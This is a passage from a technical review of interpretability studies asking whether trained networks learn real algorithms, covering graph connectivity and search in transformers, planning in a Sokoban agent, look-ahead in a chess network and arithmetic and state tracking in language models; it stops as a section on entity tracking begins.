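Renaming the nodes of a graph doesn't change which of them are connected. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer respects this symmetry and the weights are nonnegative, each layer's weights split into two parts, which they call channels. In the first layer, the parts of the attention score between nodes i and k that use both nodes' neighbors are:

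- **Algorithmic channel:** Σ AᵢₘAₖₘ, summed over all nodes m. This is the number of nodes marked in both lists.
- **Heuristic channel:** (Σ Aᵢₘ) × (Σ Aₖₘ). This multiplies the number of marks in one list by the number in the other.

The algorithmic channel never links separate components, and over several layers it computes powers of A. The heuristic channel ignores which nodes the marks refer to. In the four-node line, nodes 1 and 4 each have two marks, so the heuristic channel gives them a score of 4. Removing the edge between nodes 2 and 3 disconnects nodes 1 and 4, but their score is still 4.

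Disentangled transformers with one, two and three layers came close to this two-channel form after training from random weights, with nothing to enforce it.

### Which graphs strengthen which channel

For the proof, Ye and colleagues convert each output score Z into a probability of connection, φ = 1 − e^(−αZ), where α is a positive constant, and use log loss. Raising the score of an unconnected pair then increases the loss at a constant rate, α, while raising the score of a connected pair reduces it at a rate of α(1 − φ)/φ. The factor (1 − φ)/φ is 9 when φ is 10%, 1 when it is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. Connected pairs that already have a high φ therefore have almost no effect on training, while those with a low φ have a very large one.

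Strengthening the algorithmic channel raises scores only for connected pairs, so it never increases the loss as long as the heuristic channel is off. Strengthening the heuristic channel raises scores for both connected and unconnected pairs. Early in training, most connected pairs still have low probabilities, so both channels grow. Once the network recognizes the easy connected pairs, training on unconnected pairs weakens the heuristic channel again.

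Connected pairs beyond the network's capacity change this balance. The algorithmic channel gives them a score of zero no matter how strong it becomes, so only the heuristic channel can reduce their loss.

Suppose strengthening the heuristic channel raises all scores equally, and the data contain 100 unconnected pairs and 50 connected ones with predicted probabilities of 99%. The unconnected pairs contribute 100 units toward shrinking the channel and the connected pairs 0.5 toward growing it, so it shrinks. Adding one connected pair beyond capacity, with a predicted probability of 0.5%, contributes 199 units toward growth, so the channel grows. By the time that pair's probability reaches 1%, its contribution has fallen to 99 and the channel stops growing. The heuristic channel should therefore end up weak if the data contain only a few such pairs and strong if they contain many.

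Ye and colleagues proved part of this account, namely that when the heuristic channel is at zero, a connected graph beyond capacity pushes it up. Their result about the channel disappearing is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it assumes that the pressure from unconnected pairs outweighs the pressure from connected ones. That is nearly the same as assuming that training pushes the channel down, and they don't derive it from the mix of training graphs. They also assume that the weights are nonnegative and have the two-channel form from the start, and that the loss is averaged over all possible graphs instead of a finite sample.

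A network that loses the heuristic channel is guaranteed not to link separate components, but it could also miss some connected pairs within distance 3^L. Much of the argument therefore depends on the experiments.

### Choosing the training graphs

In one experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer disentangled transformer for 10,000 steps on random graphs with eight nodes. The heuristic channel's share of the weights rose for roughly the first 200 steps and then fell, as the argument predicts. When they trained only on graphs within the network's capacity, with diameters up to 3, the heuristic channel didn't grow, and the algorithmic channel's share approached 100%.

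They then varied the limit and tested the networks on pairs of short chains. With a limit of 4, the networks did poorly on all the test chains, and with a limit of 2 they solved only the shorter ones. A limit of 3 gave the best results overall, so the training data need some graphs at the limit of capacity. A small share of graphs beyond capacity did no harm. Networks still solved the chains perfectly when the algorithmic channel had more than about 90% of the weight.

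The remedy also worked on the two-layer transformer that had failed at first, which also uses ReLU attention but has MLPs and layer normalization. After training only on graphs with diameters of up to 9, it could solve two chains of ten nodes and did better on two cliques.

The proof doesn't include the need for training graphs at the capacity limit, which makes the theory less complete than it first appears. A three-layer network has a capacity of 27, and no graph with 20 nodes has a diameter above 19. No pair in these graphs is beyond the network's capacity, so the argument about the two channels doesn't explain why it would keep the heuristic. Yet deeper networks trained on the unrestricted 20-node graphs also failed. Ye and colleagues conclude that adding layers isn't enough to produce the algorithm, and that the data would also have to include graphs that use the extra capacity.

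### Depth-first search with one layer and with two

In the connectivity task, the network only has to report whether a route exists. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied how a transformer can find a route when each edge has a direction. The prompt lists the edges, the target and the starting node, called the root. The transformer then writes out its search one node at a time.

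It uses depth-first search. From the current node, the search moves to an unvisited child, a node that the current one has an edge to. If there is none, it backtracks to the parent, the node it came from. It always finds a reachable target, though not necessarily by a short route.

Each edge appears in the prompt as its source followed by its destination. To find a child of A, the network needs an edge whose source is A, but the answer is in the next token, which on its own contains no information about A. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a one-layer transformer can find a child in a graph of N nodes only if the product of its number of heads, width and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to N².

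The proof divides the prompt between two people. Alice knows every edge's destination, and Bob knows which edge matters. Alice's information can reach the final position only through the sums that the attention heads compute, and the product of the number of heads, the width and the precision limits how much information those sums can carry. Because Alice doesn't know which edge matters, her message has to cover all of them, and a graph can have on the order of N² edges.

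Two layers need a product of only about N log N. This reduces how much information a layer must carry to one position, but Ma and Sojoudi don't claim that it reduces the number of weights or the running time.

In the two-layer design, the first layer copies each token's predecessor into it, so an edge's destination token now also contains its source. The second layer has two heads:

- The forward head gives 2 points to every child of the current node and subtracts 2 for each time a node appears in the search so far.
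- The backtracking head gives 1 point to the parent. Completed trips to a child and back cancel out.

Negative totals from either head become zero, and the node with the most points comes next. With the edges S→A, S→B, A→C and B→T, a search from S for T can go like this:

| Search so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A: 2, B: 2 | – | A (tied with B) |
| S, A | C: 2 | S: 1 | C |
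| S, A, C | – | A: 1 | A |
| S, A, C, A | – | S: 1 | S |
| S, A, C, A, S | B: 2 | – | B |
| S, A, C, A, S, B | T: 2 | S: 1 | T |

Backtracking is always available except at the root, but an unvisited child outscores it.

### Looking ahead

Further layers can check whether a child leads to the target before the search moves there. In a second handwritten design, each edge stores the set of nodes reachable from its two ends within some distance. Each additional layer joins these sets, which doubles the distance. With k ≥ 3 layers, the search can detect a target up to 1 + 2^(k−3) moves away, which is 2 moves for three layers and 9 for six. Ma and Sojoudi note that *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found sets of reachable nodes that grow similarly with depth inside trained networks.

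Looking further ahead doesn't guarantee a shorter search, because the design checks whether a child can reach the target within the limit but doesn't compare distances. If u has edges to both v and the target, and v also has an edge to the target, the search may go through v and take two moves instead of one. Ma and Sojoudi prove an efficiency bound only for a stronger rule that always picks the child closest to the target. They don't show that their network follows this rule, or prove that training finds the look-ahead design.

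### Learning to search from one graph

The proof about training covers the two-layer design and uses gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. All the training data come from a single graph shape, a short chain leading to a node with several children. The search visits each child in turn, returning to the node after each one, and then backtracks up the chain. The loss averages over every way of renaming the nodes.

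Ma and Sojoudi proved that the network learns to choose valid moves on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. Its total loss over any valid search shrinks at least as fast as a constant times t^(−(N−1)/N), where t is training time. The forward head's scores grow like 2 log t and the backtracking head's like log t, so an unvisited child increasingly outscores the parent.

The network generalizes impressively from one shape, but the set-up leaves it little else to learn. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer by hand, along with what each head in the second layer writes, including the subtraction of visited nodes. Training adjusts only which tokens the two second-layer heads attend to. Because of the renaming, each of the four trainable matrices reduces to two numbers, one for matching nodes and one for different nodes. These eight numbers cannot encode the details of a particular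 graph.

In experiments with 16 nodes, the network chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations after about 400,000 training steps. It did so in most of them within 800 steps. It took longest to learn the situations where the current node had an edge back to its parent, because both heads then added to the parent's score.

The proof also requires small starting weights, with some entries slightly smaller than others. When all the weights started equal, the backtracking head could stay off permanently in exact arithmetic, although rounding errors or random sampling were enough to switch it on.

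Ma and Sojoudi also provide all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, so the doubts are about the assumptions, not the reasoning. The assumption that matters most for discovery is that the training data spell out every move of a depth-first search. The network learns to carry out a method it was shown, whereas the connectivity networks received only the correct answers and had to find a method themselves.

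## Evidence from inside networks that search: graphs, Sokoban and chess

Most of the networks in this section learned from correct answers, rewards or the moves that a stronger player preferred. Unlike Ma and Sojoudi's network, they were not trained on searches, so any search they carry out internally developed without examples to imitate.

Networks that search can be compared with two familiar methods, breadth-first search and look-ahead. Breadth-first search starts at one node of a graph and lists every node one edge away, then every node two edges away, and so on until it reaches the target, so the first route it finds is a shortest one. Chess players use look-ahead when they work out a move, the likely reply and their next move before judging the position.

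*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating where they lead and selecting the best. A network could therefore have a plan without searching, for instance if it had learned one good continuation for each kind of position.

### Merging paths on graphs

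Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Each transformer received a list of edges, a start node and a goal, and had to output the next node on a route to the goal.

In the trained networks, the list of numbers for each node holds a set of other nodes that it can reach. An attention layer finds a node at the edge of this set and merges that node's own set into it. On a chain 1→2→3→…, the set for node 1 can grow like this:

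| After layer | Nodes known to be reachable from node 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 to 9 |

Breadth-first search would need eight rounds to get from node 1 to node 9. It would also explore from only one node, while the network merges sets for every node at once.

To test this account, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and marked those that affected the answer. They then changed node names and positions in the input to learn what information each marked operation used. They counted an input as explained if unbroken chains of merges led from every node on the route to the final answer. Across 2,000 new inputs, path merging explained almost all the cases in the trained networks, and they didn't find it with the same test in a network with random weights. But the test discards important operations that don't fit the account, so although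 it shows that path merging takes place, they accept that other algorithms or heuristics may also be at work on some inputs.

Many of the networks' merges also used smaller sets than the largest available at that layer. The networks had more layers than the training graphs needed, so training did not require them to double the distance every time. Saparov and colleagues think this is why a network trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead could manage 13 and 14 steps but no more.

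### Training graphs and scale

Whether a network learned path merging depended on the graphs it was trained on. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and problems that require looking more than six steps ahead almost never occur. A network trained on such graphs did badly even on problems that required looking five steps ahead, although its training data included some.

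Saparov and colleagues therefore built "balanced" training graphs, in which every distance was equally common. They gave the start node several branches at least as long as the correct one, so that length didn't reveal the correct one. They also added a chain leading into the start node, so that it wasn't always the only node with no incoming edges. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested. Like Ye and colleagues in their work on connectivity, they fixed the problem by choosing training graphs on which a shortcut fails.

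The remedy stopped working on larger graphs. Among eight-layer networks trained with 14 seeds for each graph size, the share that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but network size had no clear effect on how much training was needed to find the good one.

Letting the network write out a depth-first search made the task easier. A three-layer network could then learn the task at every graph size tested, though learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation.

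Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers won't learn to search if they are trained in the standard way. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from small networks trained from scratch on one family of tasks. They acknowledge that much larger models, or models trained on easy problems first, might learn to search.

### Finding paths by distance

Transformers can also find routes without building up sets of reachable nodes. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out the shortest path between two nodes in undirected graphs with up to ten nodes. The first layer gives each edge a position in space, and edges that are close in the graph tend to get nearby positions. In the second layer, one attention head picks out the edges at the current node and another picks out the edges at the target. The researchers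 found no sign of the standard shortest-path algorithms.

These positions resemble a spectral embedding, a standard way of turning a graph's connections into coordinates. For a ring of six nodes, the embedding places the six edges 60° apart on a circle. Suppose the path runs from node 1 to node 3. The nearest edge at node 3 is edge 2–3, which is 60° from edge 1–2 and 120° from edge 1–6, so the path should go through node 2.

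Cohen and colleagues turned this into a procedure that repeatedly takes the edge closest to any edge at the target. It solved 99.32% of the test problems, and the best-known figure for the network was 99.42%. The match is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had to choose how many coordinates the procedure used, and they seem to have increased the number for each graph until the procedure succeeded, which a network can't do. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that the procedure and the network fail on the same graphs.

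Their other evidence is better. Distances in one network had a correlation of 0.92 with distances in the spectral embedding. If the theory is right, a network also needs at least as many numbers per token as the graph has edges, which is up to 45 for ten nodes. Networks with 64 or more numbers per token learned the task, and one with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. However, a small network might fail on dense graphs for other reasons, and Cohen and colleagues didn't alter the positions inside a network to see whether its path changed.

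They contrast their network with one studied by Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), a six-layer transformer that finds paths in binary trees by repeating the same step in each layer. It starts at the goal and climbs toward the root. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so there are no alternatives to explore on the way up.

All three kinds of network find routes, but only path merging resembles breadth-first search. The distance method is a heuristic because it always takes the edge that looks closest and never checks where that edge leads. The studies differ in their graphs, depth and training targets, so it isn't clear which difference led to which method.

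### A plan laid out on the board

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small maze until each one is on a target square. Good players have to plan because boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push into a corner can make the level impossible.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. The network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its internal activity over to the next move. During training, it received a reward for solving levels and lost 0.1 points per step. It had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

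Researchers first looked for a plan inside the Sokoban network using probes that predict, for each square, which way a box will next leave it. The probes got at least 90% of box moves right 50 steps in advance. A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so they also edited the network's activity to make the probe predict a different direction. The network followed the edit 49% of the time on average. Many single edits would have ruined the level, so they also tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the figure to 82%.

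A second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that probes weren't necessary. The network's activity consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Many of these are "path channels". A high number for a square in a "down" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it down. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to pass through the same square in different directions at different times.

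### Growing and pruning the plan

Because the plan is so easy to read, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace how the weights build it:

1. When a level appears, the network marks a few moves next to each box and each target.
2. Other weights extend these fragments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favor straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
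3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along the path and erase the moves that led there, so another route can take over.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

A test of the last step used a level with two equally good routes. Normally, only one route remained active after a short time, but removing the weights connecting the two directions kept both active.

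This is recognizably a form of bidirectional search, the textbook method of searching from both ends until the two searches meet. With three choices at each step, searching ten steps from one end means examining 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while searching five steps from each end means examining only 2 × 3⁵ = 486. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes to reach a similar description of this type of network, and adds that the network extends several plans in parallel.

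Unlike a textbook search that explores in order of distance, the network is not guaranteed to find a shortest path. It usually takes the shorter of two routes, but only because that route connects first. The path channels don't count steps, even though training penalized each one, and Taufeeque and colleagues were able to use this to make the agent take the longer route. Small biases in the weights break ties.

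The plan also fades over long distances. To test larger boards, the researchers replaced the output layer, which only works on 10 × 10 grids. The network then solved simple zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 on, however much extra time it had. Multiplying the weights that extend the plan by 1.2 fixed this on boards up to 25 × 25, and multiplying them by 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level. This is good evidence that the researchers had correctly identified the weights that extend the plan. It also shows that the network hadn't learned an exact algorithm, which would need no adjustment for longer corridors.

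### How much of the Sokoban network is explained

Of the 96 channels, 59 are path channels, 16 have other labels, such as the location of targets or the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what different groups of channels had stored from earlier steps:

| Channels erased | Fall in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
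| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The path channels carry most of the long-term plan, but other channels matter too. The channel labels are approximate. Predictions from a simple model based on the board and the agent's future moves had a correlation of 66% with activity in the box channels and 48% with activity in channels that combine several directions. These figures probably understate the fit, because the model can't capture rejected plans or gradual changes. The main mechanisms also appeared in four more networks trained from different seeds.

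The two studies reached different conclusions about whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't generate and compare plans. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and the extra time a level needed didn't track how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, had to do to solve it. The later study found competing routes and a mechanism that selects one. The strength of a route's activity acts as a crude value, which may be why a probe for a separate value found nothing. By their own definition, the network does search, although it compares fragments of paths instead of whole solutions.

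### Walking in circles to gain time

The plan gets longer and more accurate with more computation. Holding the agent still for six extra steps at the start of a level raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%. The agent can't normally stand still, but it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, losing 0.1 points per step.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training favored this pacing because it gives the network time to plan. Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is worst. The plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during circles and by 1.37 at comparable moments outside them. Giving the network six free steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, and these replaced many circles with waiting. A few circles are probably accidents, but the results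 of these interventions are hard to explain if most circles are accidental.

Pacing makes it harder to judge whether the agent plays optimally, because it is never part of the shortest solution but can raise the expected reward of a network that can do only a limited amount of computation per move.

### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network with the search program switched off. The network then picks each move in a single pass through 15 layers, and it is still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it stores at a particular square.

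The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. Each has one winning line, made up of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move (the "third move"). The study looked for signs of the third move while the network was choosing the first.

The researchers changed one detail of a position in a way that altered the best move but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied the activity on one square from the altered position into the original. In layer 10, copying the activity on the third move's destination square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

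One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight connecting these squares to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Stopping these heads from reading the third move's square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

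**Probing.** A simple probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe managed 15% on a network with random weights.

The probe alone would be weak evidence that the network uses this information. The interventions show that it does, but they don't show what procedure it follows. Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that the network might start from a desirable checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it, or start from possible moves and evaluate what follows. He also said that some puzzles showed no effect.

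The selection of puzzles matters here too. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles. The results therefore show that look-ahead exists in sharp tactical positions, but they provide little evidence of how much the network relies on it in ordinary play.

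### One line of play or several

Jenner and colleagues studied only the winning line, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. Filan suggested looking at positions with two ways to win, and Jenner had already tried something similar on a few puzzles. Blocking either winning move left the network's evaluation of the position high, but blocking both made it drop sharply, as expected if the network represented each move as enough to win.

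*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to 609 puzzles that have an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. This is the best evidence so far that the network represents more than one continuation, which a search requires. A network with two separately learned patterns might also switch when one fails, so the result doesn't establish that the network compares the lines by where they end.

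Cruz also found traces of the player's later moves, the fifth and seventh in the sequence. The seventh was only faintly decodable and is probably near the network's limit. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. In three-move puzzles where the second and third moves landed elsewhere, no single head had a strong effect. A general search procedure would treat these positions alike, so the network more likely has several specialized routines that share some parts.

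### Finding the best move and not playing it

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move the same chess network would play if its later layers were disabled. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move appeared at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

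An early layer could find the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, until the final MLP displaced it.

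The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, so they shifted the activity in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shift raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures.

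The 71.7% supports their explanation, but less specifically than it first appears, because with the same shift the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so making the network bolder should help with puzzles in general, whether or not it had already found the answer.

The training objective favored the correct moves that the network lost. The network learned to imitate the preferences of Leela's search program, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93% of its weight on the correct move. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct a preference that works well elsewhere. The final layer does improve play in ordinary games, raising the network's rating in their tournament from 1670 to 2268.

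## Evidence from language models: arithmetic and state tracking

Each network discussed so far learned a single task or game. Language models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text, and only a small part of that text is sums or puzzles. They can still solve many of these problems, and researchers have looked inside several models to see whether they use exact methods.

### A bag of heuristics

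The column addition taught in school is exact for whole numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a method of this kind in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, but didn't find one. These models read a small number as a single token, so they can answer a short sum in one pass through their layers, without writing out any steps.

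Researchers identified the parts of the network that matter by replacing the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different arithmetic problem. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or an answer within some range, and many directly raise the logits of matching answers.

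For 226 − 68, one of these neurons favors answers between 150 and 180. The table adds two invented neurons of kinds that the study also found, and gives each candidate a point for every neuron that favors it:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 140 to 165 | Ends in 8 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The neurons identify 158 only in combination, much as several circles together identify the answer in small modular addition networks. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

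The researchers tested their labels by disabling every neuron with a given label. Accuracy on sums that fit the label fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it usually fell less on other sums. Disabling the neurons that matched a particular sum also lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons that didn't. These tests are better evidence than the labels themselves, because a label needed only a 60% overlap with a neuron's strongest responses. By that standard, 91% of the important neurons had one.

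Enough accurate clues could in principle identify every answer, but the models still made mistakes. The sums they got wrong had plenty of matching neurons, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit than matching neurons did for sums the models got right.

### Helices and parallel paths

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found more order in similar models. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Each model represents the numbers as points on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line, along which the numbers increase, with four circles on which they repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

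In 36 + 59, for example, the two numbers sit at 216° and 324° on the circle with period 10. These angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and they add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, so it is useful for finding the rough size of the answer but unreliable for its last digit. The numbers 95 and 195 share the same position on every circle but have different positions on the straight line.

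One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix replaced its activity for the first number in a sum with the fitted helix position of another number. This raised the logit of the answer to the sum with the substituted number by 7.2. Copying the substituted number's full activity raised it by 8.3, and using a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.1. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build the helix position of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

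Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. In small networks, that step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that the models add on circles, but it doesn't show which version they use.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a third account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, by approximating its MLPs with 30 million units that are easier to interpret, called features, and tracing how these affect one another. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path uses a memorized table of one-digit sums to determine that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Combining the two paths gives the right answer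 whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

The same table entry is active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the year should be 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. They caution that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so these examples show that the mechanism exists but not how often the model relies on it.

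### One mechanism at several levels

These accounts mostly describe the same kind of mechanism at different levels. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the inputs to the important neurons as waves with the helix's periods, and the modeled inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 in a + b responds to sums with certain last digits, so Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder rule. A neuron that follows a wave with a longer period would look like a rule about ranges. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also carry information about last digits and ranges. Classifying the same neurons both by wave period and by rule would test this connection directly.

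The helix doesn't explain all arithmetic, though. It did worse than a generic summary of the same size on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Nikankin and colleagues also found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operator were unique to that operator.

The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "algorithm", which Nikankin and colleagues reserve for robust procedures. In the broader sense of the word, the models have an inexact algorithm for short sums.

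Models seem to use the same mechanism for different ways of posing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model succeeded in one format and failed in another, they copied these neurons' activity from the success to the failure, which corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from how a shared circuit is activated. But the copied activity already favored the right answer, so the result is better evidence that the formats share a final stage than it is of what went wrong earlier.

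Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this is typical of language models. They say an output comes from parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, which can reinforce or override one another. If so, a single answer, right or wrong, is only weak evidence of whether the model has a sound method.

### Carries in long sums

Long numbers are harder to add because models usually write the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry from any column to its right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B handles these carries when it adds three ten-digit numbers.

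They define a column's carry potential as the sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6.

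The model's internal activity varied smoothly with this potential. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with some noise and then rounds it down. A small error wouldn't change the carry when the potential is 1.51, but if the tens added up to 19 and the units to 9, the potential would be 1.99, and a slight overestimate would produce a carry of 2. This explains why most errors are off by one and cluster near the thresholds. These errors are better evidence for the proposal than the smooth variation is.

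*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) offers a simpler account, in which models predict each carry using only the next column to the right. This works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for several. With two numbers, the next column determines the carry unless its digits add up to exactly 9, which happens 10% of the time with random digits. With three numbers, the carry is uncertain when the digits add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, which happens 20% of the time. The two accounts may be compatible, because noise in the carry potential would hide the small contributions of distant columns first.

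### Tracking permutations

State tracking means following how a situation changes through a series of events. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and report their order after each one. Most runs started from Pythia-160M, a model already trained on ordinary text.

The obvious method applies the rearrangements one at a time. Li and colleagues found no evidence of it. Instead, the models learned one of two other mechanisms:

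- **Associative.** Each layer combines neighboring stretches of the sequence, so the stretches double in length from layer to layer. Seven rounds cover 128 rearrangements.
- **Parity-associative.** Early layers work out whether the whole sequence amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, which takes only a count of the odd rearrangements. This rules out half the possible orders, or 60 of the 120 for five objects. Later layers find the rest of the answer by a process like the associative one.

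To distinguish the mechanisms, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activity over longer and longer stretches of it, one layer at a time. In associative models, the stretch they needed to restore grew exponentially with depth. Parity-associative models showed a second pattern, in which partial restoration could give an answer with the wrong parity. Probes for parity and the models' attention to odd rearrangements were consistent with this division. Li and colleagues point out that any model using one of these mechanisms must show its signs, but a model that shows them could still work differently in detail.

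Changing only the order of the training data was sometimes enough to switch the mechanism. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms, while Pythia models tended toward the associative one if they had been pretrained on text and toward the parity-associative one if they hadn't. Li and colleagues could also choose the mechanism by training models on another task first. Models first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative mechanism, and models first trained to predict the next item in sequences with recurring themes always learned the associative one. Training first on random sequences had no such effect.

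Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. In associative models, accuracy on the full answer and on its parity dropped at the same length. In parity-associative models, accuracy on the full answer dropped first, so at some lengths the model still got the parity right but gave the wrong order. Associative models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did.

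Depth probably doesn't limit the models, since Pythia-160M has 12 layers, and 12 rounds of doubling would cover 4,096 rearrangements. Like the sorting networks, the models learned something that works at the lengths they were trained on.

### Tracking objects in ordinary text

These models were trained intensively on one puzzle. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses short texts about seven boxes to test models that had no such training. Each text lists what is in the boxes, describes objects going in and out, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

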